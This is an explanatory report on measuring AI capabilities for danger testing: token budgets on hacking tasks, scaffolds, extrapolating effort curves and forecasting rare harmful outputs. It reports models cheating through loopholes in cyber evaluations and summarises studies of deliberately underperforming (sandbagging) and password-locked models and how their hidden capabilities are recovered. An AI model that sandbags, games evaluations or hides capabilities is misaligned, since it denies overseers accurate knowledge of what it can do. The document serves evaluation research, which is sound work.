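Token budgets strongly affect performance on hacking tasks, which are the closest of these benchmarks to a danger that governments worry about. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported a joint study with the security company Irregular. AISI allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed them up to 1,000 turns. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

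The success rate rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, which is about 18 points per tenfold increase, or a little over 5 per doubling. AISI also warns that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, so some of the 8 per cent may be tasks that more runs at 10 million tokens would have solved.

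The long runs were cheap, costing AISI an average of about $10 each at the 50-million-token limit and always less than $60. Irregular proposes judging budgets by the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This tends to fall as the budget becomes large enough for some attempts to succeed, then rise as failing runs use more tokens. AISI suggests finding the budget where this cost is lowest, to estimate capability without overspending.

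The token budget with the lowest cost per success can be a poor place to stop when measuring the elicitation gap. Suppose, in AISI's example, that a 2-million-token run costs $0.40 and a 50-million-token run costs $10. A success then costs $8 on average with the small budget and $33 with the large one. But repeated runs with the small budget would never complete a task that takes at least 10 million tokens, so an attacker who needs such a task done would pay the higher price.

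In the mid-2026 analysis, AISI expressed the effect of tokens as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI used its capture-the-flag tasks and a probability of 80 per cent. For the best models, a twentyfold increase in tokens, from 2.5 million to 50 million, raised the estimated horizon about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

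AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, it compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a person would take. Token use rose with human time, though with a lot of variation. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

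The token budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI had earlier estimated, with 2.5 million tokens per task, that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. As an illustration, making the 4.7-month trend 60 per cent steeper would shorten the doubling time to 2.9 months, and the horizon would grow by a factor of 17 over a year instead of 6. The trends differ for the same models because the smaller budget limits the newer ones more.

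By December 2026, a cap of 50 million tokens was no longer generous. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

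Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at most six runs could have finished within the March study's cap of 50 million. Under that cap, the model would have scored 50 per cent or less.

These results give one point on the curve, under one set of conditions. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models better access to the internal network than AISI had intended. But Help Net Security also reports AISI's view that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the model could improve the results. A score of 100 per cent can't rise, so measuring any improvement on it would require a harder network.

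Testers also need to check how a model succeeded. In July 2026, AISI reported that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model is more likely to find a loophole the longer it searches, part of the rise in an effort curve comes from loopholes rather than skill.

### Engineers' time, scaffolds and fine-tuning

Tokens are the easiest kind of effort to plot because a computer counts them automatically. To get better performance from a model, people can also spend weeks improving its scaffold, or collect data and fine-tune it, but hardly any curves plot performance against this kind of work.

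METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 comes close to measuring performance against elicitation effort. Its four scaffolds roughly followed the progress of METR's own engineering over the previous year, so in principle their scores could be plotted as a curve of performance against labour. The best scaffold used a second copy of GPT-4, which METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings to judge possible actions. This work added only 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant.

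METR describes this as "nontrivial effort" but doesn't give the hours. It spent only a day or two improving the prompt for raw GPT-4, which scored 5 per cent, and thinks more time would probably have raised that score. The 26-point gain it credits to OpenAI's post-training therefore depends partly on how little time it spent on raw GPT-4.

More engineering doesn't reliably raise scores. METR tried two scaffolds that other people had built, a version of AutoGPT and a ReAct agent made with the LangChain toolkit. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

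METR (2026) found something similar with much more polished software. It compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models, by measuring time horizons on software tasks. Neither tool made a statistically significant difference. When METR repeatedly resampled the data, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with a plain ReAct loop in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's Triframe scaffold in 14.5 per cent.

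To check whether the commercial tools simply needed more tokens, METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, but the preliminary result barely changed. A likelier explanation is that the developers built these tools for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. METR adds that its adaptations of both tools were still rough, and that small changes might make them moderately better.

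So the companies' work on these tools produced no measurable improvement on METR's tasks, although it may have helped paying customers a great deal. By contrast, better scaffolds nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, as the previous section described. How much an hour of engineering improves performance depends on the model, the task and the engineer's goal. It can also depend on how well the scaffold suits the model. In METR's preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

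### Recording effort

METR's 2024 guidelines deal with the lack of a natural scale for effort by giving testers a rule for when to stop. Testers first improve the model's performance on practice tasks. They can stop once they have fixed all spurious failures and dealt with either every major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important. They then run the real test, record why each unsuccessful run failed, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically.

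This rule lets an outsider check the work, and METR explains how to do so from the transcripts. But the rule is defined by types of failure, not by hours or money. One team might fix its top five in an afternoon and another in three months, and both would have followed the guidelines.

The AI Security Institute's 2025 protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist that asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and work through the available prompting techniques. It also requires them to record attempts that didn't help, which is especially useful for an effort curve because a record of successes alone would make elicitation look easier than it was. The institute nonetheless calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats the more creative parts as evolving norms.

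Published results fall well short of either standard. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed about 60 papers, model reports and leaderboards for their seven benchmarks. They found no token budget in 69 per cent, no cost limit in 93 per cent, and no statement of how many answers a run could submit in 46 per cent. Their survey didn't cover engineers' time.

### Why the axes don't combine

An agent's token count depends on whether testers include the text it rereads at every step. Suppose an agent works for 100 steps and adds 1,000 tokens to its record each time. The finished record contains 100,000 tokens, but if testers count everything the model read at each step, as METR did in 2024, the total is about 5 million. A budget of 500,000 tokens would therefore be ample for this run if testers counted only the finished record, but far too small if they also counted rereading.

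Tokens, computing time and engineers all have a price, so money could serve as a common unit of effort. But the performance a given sum buys depends on the number of attempts, because people pay for a scaffold once and for tokens on every attempt. Suppose $20,000 of engineering would raise a success rate from 30 to 40 per cent, and so would spending $50 instead of $10 on tokens for each attempt. The extra tokens are cheaper for fewer than 500 attempts, and the engineering is cheaper for more. A criminal with one target would therefore get a different amount of performance from $20,000 than a gang with thousands of targets would.

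Elicitation is also harder for some actors than for others. An experienced engineer may do in a day what a novice can't do in a month, and some methods, such as unrestricted fine-tuning of a closed model, aren't available to everyone.

The value of one kind of effort also depends on the others. Context compaction, for example, may take an engineer a few days to build. It adds nothing to a run of 100,000 tokens, because the model can still read the whole record, but without something like it the model would struggle to use 50 million. Performance therefore depends on tokens, labour and training together, and an effort curve shows one slice of that relationship. AISI's published curves all vary the number of tokens and hold the scaffold fixed.

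Labour is also much harder to measure. A single long run gives the success rate at every smaller token budget without further runs. Nobody can do this with engineers, because they remember what they have already tried. A proper curve for labour would need many separate teams, each starting from nothing with the same model and stopping after a different number of weeks.

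## Extending an effort curve beyond the tested range

An effort curve ends at the largest budget the testers could afford, and an attacker may have a larger one. Testing at that budget would solve the problem, but evaluators are short of money and time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that their computing costs are soaring and that some get far less time with a model than they used to. In March 2026, AISI suggested extrapolating from shorter, cheaper runs. In its mid-2026 summary, AISI still listed this as an open question and said it was developing methods.

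An extrapolation adds three assumptions to the measurements. The first is a functional form, which is the mathematical shape of the curve, such as a straight line. The second is a stopping point, which is the budget at which the analyst reads off the answer. The third is an error model, which is a rule for how far that answer may be from the truth.

### Three curves through the same two points

In AISI's illustration, the success rate rises from 5 per cent at 2 million tokens to 30 per cent at 50 million. Suppose both figures are exact measurements, and someone wants to know the success rate at 1 billion tokens. That budget is large but realistic, since AISI notes that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

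Let $S$ be the success rate, as a fraction, and $x$ the logarithm (base 10) of the number of tokens. The simplest form is log-linear, in which each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of points:

$$S = \alpha + \beta x.$$

The slope is about 17.9 percentage points per tenfold increase. Extending the curve from 50 million to 1 billion, a factor of 20, adds another 23 points and gives 53 per cent.

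In a logistic curve, each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of success by the same number:

$$\ln\frac{S}{1-S} = \alpha + \beta x.$$

The odds are 1 to 19 at the smaller budget and 3 to 7 at the larger one, so they rise by a factor of about 4.5 for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, another twentyfold increase would bring the odds to about 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

A saturating curve levels off at a ceiling $L$ below 100 per cent. One version scales down the logistic curve:

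$$S = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta x)}}.$$

With a ceiling of 35 per cent, the success rate at 1 billion tokens is just under 35 per cent.

| Form | 2 million | 10 million | 50 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 5% | 17.5% | 30% | 53% |
| Logistic | 5% | 13.1% | 30% | 75% |
| Levelling off at 35% | 5% | 17.5% | 30% | 34.8% |

Only the figures for 2 and 50 million tokens come from AISI. The others depend on the formula chosen. If the danger threshold were 50 per cent, the choice of formula would determine whether the model exceeded it.

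The 35 per cent ceiling is especially hard to justify, because the two measurements give no reason to choose it. A ceiling of 50 per cent gives 47 per cent at 1 billion tokens, and a ceiling of 100 per cent gives the ordinary logistic curve. By changing the ceiling, an analyst can get any answer from just over 30 per cent to 75 per cent and still fit both points exactly.

More measurements inside the tested range would only partly narrow the choice of curve. A third measurement at 10 million tokens could separate the logistic curve from the other two, given a few hundred runs. But the log-linear curve and the one that levels off at 35 per cent give the same value there, and they are never more than about 1.1 points apart between 2 and 50 million tokens. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 6,000 independent runs of about 25 million tokens each. At 1 billion tokens the same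 two curves are 18 points apart, and about 30 runs would distinguish them. Testing at this larger budget would also be cheaper in this example than collecting enough data to extrapolate to it. If a 50-million-token run costs $10, as AISI's did on average, and the price rises in proportion to tokens, the 30 long runs would cost about $6,000 and the 6,000 shorter ones about $30,000.

### Why success can rise in a straight line

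The evidence for log-linear growth comes mainly from hacking tests. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (March 2026) compared seven models on two simulated attacks and found log-linear growth with no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. But McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on one of those attacks, The Last Ones, and two levelled off, so the pattern does not hold for every model even inside the tested range.

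A straight line can't continue for ever. In the worked example, it is below zero under about 1 million tokens and above 100 per cent beyond about 410 billion.

The straight stretch probably comes from the mix of short and long tasks in the test. The tokens needed grow roughly as a power of the time a human would take, and AISI puts the exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. If a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly over that scale, each tenfold increase in budget lets the model complete a similar number of new tasks, and the success rate rises in a straight line. The line bends when the benchmark runs out of longer tasks, or when the remaining ones are too hard for the model at any length. Its slope therefore depends partly on the benchmark, which is a reason not to apply it to a real attack.

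Another way to extrapolate is to use AISI's exponent. Increasing the budget from 50 million to 1 billion tokens would cover tasks 20 times as long if the exponent is 1.0, and about 70 times as long if it is 0.7. This calculation estimates only which tasks the budget could cover, not whether the model would succeed at them.

### Power laws for repeated attempts

If an attacker spends extra tokens on separate attempts, rather than on one long run, there is more theory to work with. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues published *Large Language Monkeys*, a study of models that get many independent attempts at each problem and succeed if any attempt is right. Let $\bar{S}_k$ be the average success rate after $k$ attempts. They found that

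$$-\ln \bar{S}_k \approx a k^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. A relationship of this kind, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, is a power law.

To apply it to the worked example, we can treat 50 million tokens as 25 attempts of 2 million each, and 1 billion as 500 attempts. The two measurements then give $a \approx 3.0$, $b \approx 0.28$ and a projection of 60 per cent, which is between the log-linear and logistic projections.

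Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this result is odd. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a particular problem at each attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The chance of failure therefore shrinks exponentially, much faster than under a power law. They confirmed this problem by problem, using data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that people had tried to get past models' safeguards.

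The power law appears only in the average across problems, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of all problems at the first attempt. If every problem has a 50 per cent chance of being solved on each attempt, nine attempts leave only 0.2 per cent unsolved. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, nine attempts leave 10 per cent unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1 per cent. The easy problems are solved early, and a shrinking group of very hard ones determines the rest of the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent $b$ appears exactly when the number of problems with a chance near $p$ of being solved per attempt is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$ for very small $p$.

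This also explains why one small model, Llama 3 8B, was an exception. Repeated attempts to get past its safeguards succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Every request got through within the number of attempts allowed, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average.

Schaeffer and colleagues forecast the curve by estimating how the chances of success on a single attempt are distributed, rather than by fitting a line to the average success rate. On artificial data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error about tenfold. The usual method would have needed 100 to 10,000 times as much compute to match that accuracy.

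But testers know least about the hardest problems, which determine the far end of the curve. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all of 100 attempts 99 per cent of the time, so the problem will look impossible. If a tenth of the problems are impossible, success will level off at 90 per cent, however well a power law fits the data. The theory also assumes independent attempts, so it may not apply to one long run in which the model learns from its mistakes. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper on dividing a budget among agents, uses a power law more cautiously, requiring the exponent to hold only within the range of budgets it compares.

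### How far an attacker would go

*Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (Tommaso Cerruti, May 2026) proposes that evaluators decide when to stop testing based on what an attacker might do. An attacker can generate many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve an attack and put more computation into the approaches that look promising. If the payoff is large, spending a lot on this is rational. Cerruti therefore wants safety evaluations to assess risk at several levels of adversarial effort and to state the conditions under which each safety claim applies. Noam Brown's talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026) similarly argues for plotting performance against compute, and for company safety frameworks that account for realistic high-compute use.

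The economic argument can be turned into a number. An attacker who cares only about money should keep adding tokens as long as the last dollar spent adds at least a dollar to the expected payoff. Suppose the attack is worth $V$ dollars, tokens cost $c$ dollars per million, and success follows the log-linear curve with a slope of $\beta$ per tenfold increase. The best budget, in millions of tokens, is then

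$$t^* = \frac{\beta V}{c \ln 10}.$$

With the slope from the worked example ($\beta = 0.179$) and tokens at $0.20 per million, an attacker can justify using 1 billion tokens ($200) on an attack worth about $2,600, and 10 billion tokens on an attack worth ten times as much.

However, the stopping point depends on the curve the analyst is trying to project. If success levels off at 35 per cent, the same $2,600 attack justifies only about 180 million tokens. A real attacker wouldn't know the curve either, and might stop too early or too late. Some attackers aren't after money at all, so the analyst has to estimate their budget from intelligence about their resources.

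The budget also needs to be specified together with an elicitation method. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends matching elicitation effort to the attacker's technical skill and registering that choice in advance. Extending the effort curve for a novice who only types prompts would not produce the curve for an expert who can fine-tune the model, however large the budget.

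### Forecasts of rare outputs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) checked projections of this general kind against known outcomes. Its horizontal axis is the number of queries to a model. A developer may test a few hundred queries before release, and users then send billions, so an output too rare to appear in testing can still appear in use.

They began by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that fails in a single test may have a chance of 1 in 1,000, and that figure contains more information than the failure does. They then used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If $p_n$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, their method assumes that for large $n$

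$$-\ln p_n \approx A n^{-B},$$

which has the same form as the power law for repeated attempts. They estimated the constants $A$ and $B$ from the ten highest-scoring queries in the test set.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1 per cent, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 per cent. Between these two points, $-\ln p_n$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 5 per cent, and the worst in 100,000 about 13 per cent.

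The main experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each substance, fitted their method to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. On average the forecast was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of focusing on the highest, was off by a factor of about 250.

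The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of these probabilities were so small that even such large misses averaged less than 2 percentage points. The direction of the errors matters more for safety, and the method did fairly well on this, underestimating in 34 per cent of cases compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

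Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, but an attacker doesn't need that exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The average forecast error was 17 percentage points. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the best query would succeed more than half the time.

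These results support projecting over two or three orders of magnitude when the only change is more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not test changes in the kind of query, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model's answers. Their forecasts also lack intervals, since they leave uncertainty estimates to future work. The method forecasts how often a model will do something it can already do, but an effort curve for hacking also depends on whether the model can finish a long and difficult task.

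### Forecasts of agents' progress

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) comes closer to addressing AISI's open question. It tests whether forecasters can predict how well an AI research agent will do from the first 5 to 20 per cent of its budget. The data came from 13 public sources that record an agent's best score so far at each point in its run. The forecasters were two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and a program built to extrapolate learning curves.

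On the eight sources that published every evaluation, none of the forecasters did better than assuming that the score would stay where it was. In a single run, the score stays flat for long stretches between jumps, and the language models forecast gains that never came. A smooth effort curve averages many such runs, so it may be easier to extend. Seeing more runs of the same task did help GPT-5.6 Sol rank tasks by their room for improvement, and a measure of how well it ranked them rose from 0.42 with two runs to 0.63 with eight. Such a ranking can help testers decide which tasks should get a larger budget, but not what score to expect.

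*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a trial ends before every patient has recovered or died. A run that stops unsuccessfully at 10 million tokens is "censored", meaning that success would have taken more than 10 million tokens, if it came at all. The method uses such runs to calculate an upper bound on the effort the next task will need, with a guaranteed rate of being right. This is more careful than counting every stopped run as a permanent failure. But the data contain no successes beyond the length of the longest run, so any estimate of how many would come later must assume something about the curve.

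### What a confidence interval covers

Suppose the testers in the worked example made 100 separate runs at each budget. Chance alone would move both measured success rates by a few points. Under the log-linear form, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate at 1 billion tokens runs from about 36 to 71 per cent. With 1,000 runs at each budget, it narrows to 48 to 59 per cent.

That interval covers only sampling noise. With the logistic form, the same 1,000 runs give an interval from 68 to 81 per cent, which doesn't overlap with the first. At least one interval must be wrong, and more runs at the same two budgets would only narrow both. An analyst could widen the interval by averaging over several forms, but they all fit the data equally well, so the analyst would have to choose the weights by judgement.

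Even sampling noise is easy to understate. Repeating the same 12 tasks a thousand times gives a precise success rate for those tasks, but the testers remain unsure about the rate on other tasks. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* allows for this by treating each task, rather than each run, as an independent observation.

A change of regime causes a different kind of error, because the process that produced the measurements no longer operates. For example, a curve measured on runs too short to need context compaction contains no information about how the model performs once the scaffold starts summarising earlier work. Performance may stall at that point, or get worse as the model loses track of what it has done. It can also jump if a longer run gives the model time to find another way to solve the task or to build a tool that makes the remaining steps easy.

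AISI's hacking tests show how misleading a flat curve can be. AISI reports that many older models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their progress and could not recover from mistakes. From November 2025, new models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing report, plots success against token budget with 95 per cent confidence bands and finds that more tokens made almost no difference to one model on Cybench. The bands show how precisely the testers knew that model's curve, but they don't account for a change in the scaffold, let alone a new model.

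An attacker can also change the regime deliberately. Princeton CITP's *The "Bubble" of Risk* describes experiments in which using about $36 of computing to improve a hacking agent with fairly simple methods raised its success rate on one benchmark by more than 40 per cent. Extending the original agent's token curve would not have predicted this gain, and gains from methods not yet invented are even harder to predict.

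### What a held-out test would establish

Testers can check an extrapolation directly by hiding the larger-budget results from the analyst. The analyst fits the curve to the smaller-budget runs and writes down a forecast, which is then compared with the hidden results.

Researchers who study training already test how well formulas extrapolate. *Skaling* (2026) compares formulas that predict a language model's error from its size and its amount of training data. Each formula was fitted to training runs that used little compute, then used to predict the results of 112 runs that used much more. The best general formula was off by 0.6 per cent on average, and the standard one by about four times as much. The data and fitting procedure were the same, so the difference came from the functional form. Training error varies much more smoothly than an agent's success rate, so forecasts for agents are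 likely to have larger errors.

For agents, part of this test needs almost no extra compute. Testers who have finished runs of 50 million tokens can fit a curve to the first 2.5 million and check how well it predicts the rest. That is a twentyfold step, the same as going from 50 million to 1 billion. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses finished runs in a similar way, by imposing lower budgets on them afterwards. It also shows a limit of this approach. DeepSeek v4 Pro appeared to gain almost nothing from a larger budget on Cybench, but only because its runs had stopped at a low cap, which left hardly any high-budget work to examine.

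Measuring performance past the cap requires new runs. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) ran a small test of this with agents that had to turn their own skills into cheap software. Many runs had used up the normal budget of 5 million tokens. When the researchers let agents continue, some improved substantially, but most still fell short for other reasons. A larger cap could not have helped one agent, which stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left after answering 49 questions, when there were actually millions.

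In the worked example, 100 runs at 1 billion tokens would cost about $20,000 and measure the success rate to within about 10 points. A result of 50 per cent would rule out both the logistic curve and the 35 per cent ceiling. It would not prove the log-linear form right, because it would also be compatible with a curve whose ceiling is slightly above 50 per cent and, just barely, with the power law's prediction of 60 per cent.

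Repeating the test on many models and sets of tasks would show how large the errors usually are. Suppose testers made 40 such forecasts, each over a twentyfold increase in budget, and 36 came within 15 points of the result. They could then attach a 15-point margin to later forecasts and expect about nine in ten results to fall within it. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, that margin would account for errors from using the wrong functional form and from any regime changes among the 40 cases. It would apply only to twentyfold budget increases with similar models, tasks and scaffolds.

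## Estimating the effect of methods nobody has tried

A good record of forecasts with one scaffold is a reason to trust the next forecast with that scaffold. It is no guide to what a different method would achieve. If $T$ is the set of methods the testers tried and $b$ is the actor's budget, even perfect extrapolation can only establish

$$\max_{m \in T} S(m, b).$$

The elicitation gap depends on the same maximum taken over $M$, which contains every method the actor could use by the chosen date. If $M$ includes everything in $T$, the maximum over $M$ is at least as high as the maximum over $T$. If scores are percentages, it also can't exceed 100. Any tighter bound requires an assumption about how the untried methods compare with the tried ones.

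A flat curve for one scaffold doesn't show how a model would perform with another. If a model scores 40 per cent with one scaffold at every budget from 5 million to 50 million tokens, that is good evidence of how it would score with the same scaffold at 60 million. But the curve for a second scaffold might be flat at 30 per cent or rise past 70, and the first scaffold's results are compatible with both. Compute-equivalent gains have the same limit, because they describe enhancements that somebody has already applied.

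### Ceilings that moved

McFadyen and colleagues found, for example, that most curves for a single long run on Humanity's Last Exam had levelled off, but that splitting the same token budget across ten short runs raised the solve rate from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent.

Fine-tuning can also raise the ceiling on a model's performance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which one team trained five models and another tried to identify which of them were deliberately underperforming. Baobab, one of the models that was not doing so, scored 49.9 per cent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The second team then fine-tuned it on a single correct solution written by a stronger model, and its score rose by 10 percentage points.

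Some of that rise may not be new performance. The rules allowed the first team to make honest models up to 5 points worse than the originals, so the fine-tuning may partly have repaired damage. The second team also kept the stage of training with the highest score, which favours lucky results. But Llama 3.1 8B, which nobody had tampered with, also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks after the same treatment.

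*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. When instructed to underperform on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B scored 16.5 per cent. Writing the start of each answer for the model raised the score to 28 per cent, about what random guessing would achieve on four options. Fine-tuning on a few correct answers raised it to 74 per cent.

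These cases show that an apparent ceiling can be false, but not how often, because researchers have more reason to publish a method that raises the ceiling than one that doesn't. Many changes of method achieve little. METR, for example, tried Claude Code and Codex and found no significant improvement over its own scaffolds.

### Capabilities that researchers hid on purpose

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much capability is left to find, so nobody can calculate what share of it a method recovers. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding a model's capabilities. They fine-tuned a capable model so that it answered well when the prompt contained a password and imitated a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good performance without using the password.

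On tasks with long answers, such as coding or mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information. Fine-tuning on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. But when the demonstrations came from a mediocre model, performance usually stayed well below what the locked model achieved with the password, however many demonstrations the researchers used.

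Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to check answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and to explain errors in code. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model, which was imitating a very weak model, rarely produced a correct solution to reward. The locked model did have the mathematical ability, so a failed attempt at reinforcement learning is weak evidence that a capability is missing.

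For *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues built password-locked models and circuit-broken models, whose internal processing is disrupted when the password is absent. Niyigaba and colleagues later tried to recover the hidden performance of four of these models, all versions of Mistral. The table shows the accuracy they reached, rounded to whole percentages. The last method in the table compares the activity of a model's attention heads (components that pass information between parts of the text) when the model answers honestly and when it underperforms. It then trains small adjustments to the heads whose connections with related heads weaken most.

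| Method | Locked, base model | Locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

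No method is best for every model. Five solved examples did nearly as well as anything else on the locked models but recovered less than half as much as the best method on the circuit-broken base model. Full fine-tuning did well on the circuit-broken model but poorly on the locked ones, possibly in part because it had few demonstrations to learn from. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Even so, a tester who relied on full fine-tuning would have reported 18 per cent for a model that could reach 51 per cent with a better prompt.

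The attention-head method came within 6 points of the best result on all four models. A tester in 2025 could not have included it, because Niyigaba and colleagues had not yet published it. On the hardest model it beat the next best method by 5 points, but the results varied too much over five trials to be certain of that lead.

In Taylor and colleagues' contest, two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, had hidden capabilities. The second team spent much of its first 160 hours on prompting, including sixteen system prompts, and this mostly misled it. Cedar improved less with prompting than some of the models without hidden capabilities did. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration recovered all the hidden performance of both Cedar and Oak. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak, so the Oak result comes from a later analysis.

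Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking tasks, and the demonstration had to come from that set. Fine-tuning Oak on other subjects made almost no difference to its hacking performance. This seriously limits the method's use in danger testing, because there may be no correct demonstration of a novel attack or an open-ended research project.

Oak's score with the password was only another lower bound, although it was supposed to be the model's true level. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by 13 points, while the single demonstration raised it by about 35.

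Natural capabilities may be harder to recover than these artificial ones. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a locked model can follow one simple rule about when to do badly, while an ordinary model may fail for many complicated reasons. They had also trained their models to do the task well, which probably made the skill easier to recover. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a finding that harmless, unrelated fine-tuning can erase most behaviours that researchers build into test models. If the locking is that easy to undo, a high recovery rate is weaker evidence that an elicitation method works well.

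However, most ordinary models haven't been trained to conceal anything, so a tester doesn't have to overcome resistance like Cedar's.

These experiments provide evidence about $G_{\text{untried}}$, the part of the gap due to existing methods that testers did not use. In each one, a known password unlocks the capability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models don't represent gains from tools or from fine-tuning that teaches new skills. For $G_{\text{future}}$, the part due to later inventions, no password exists, so no experiment can measure what share of it a method recovered.

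### Counting what is still unseen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a forest survey missed. Common species are almost certain to turn up, so they carry little information about the missing ones. As *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains, nearly all the information comes from the species that appear only once or twice.

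The Good–Turing estimator uses the species that appear once. If $n$ is the number of individuals caught and $f_1$ the number of species caught exactly once, the probability that the next individual belongs to a new species is about

$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose a survey catches 1,000 insects, and 20 species appear only once. If we remove one insect at random, there is a 2 per cent chance that its species doesn't appear among the other 999. The next insect caught would be compared with 1,000 others instead of 999, so the chance that its species is new is also about 2 per cent.

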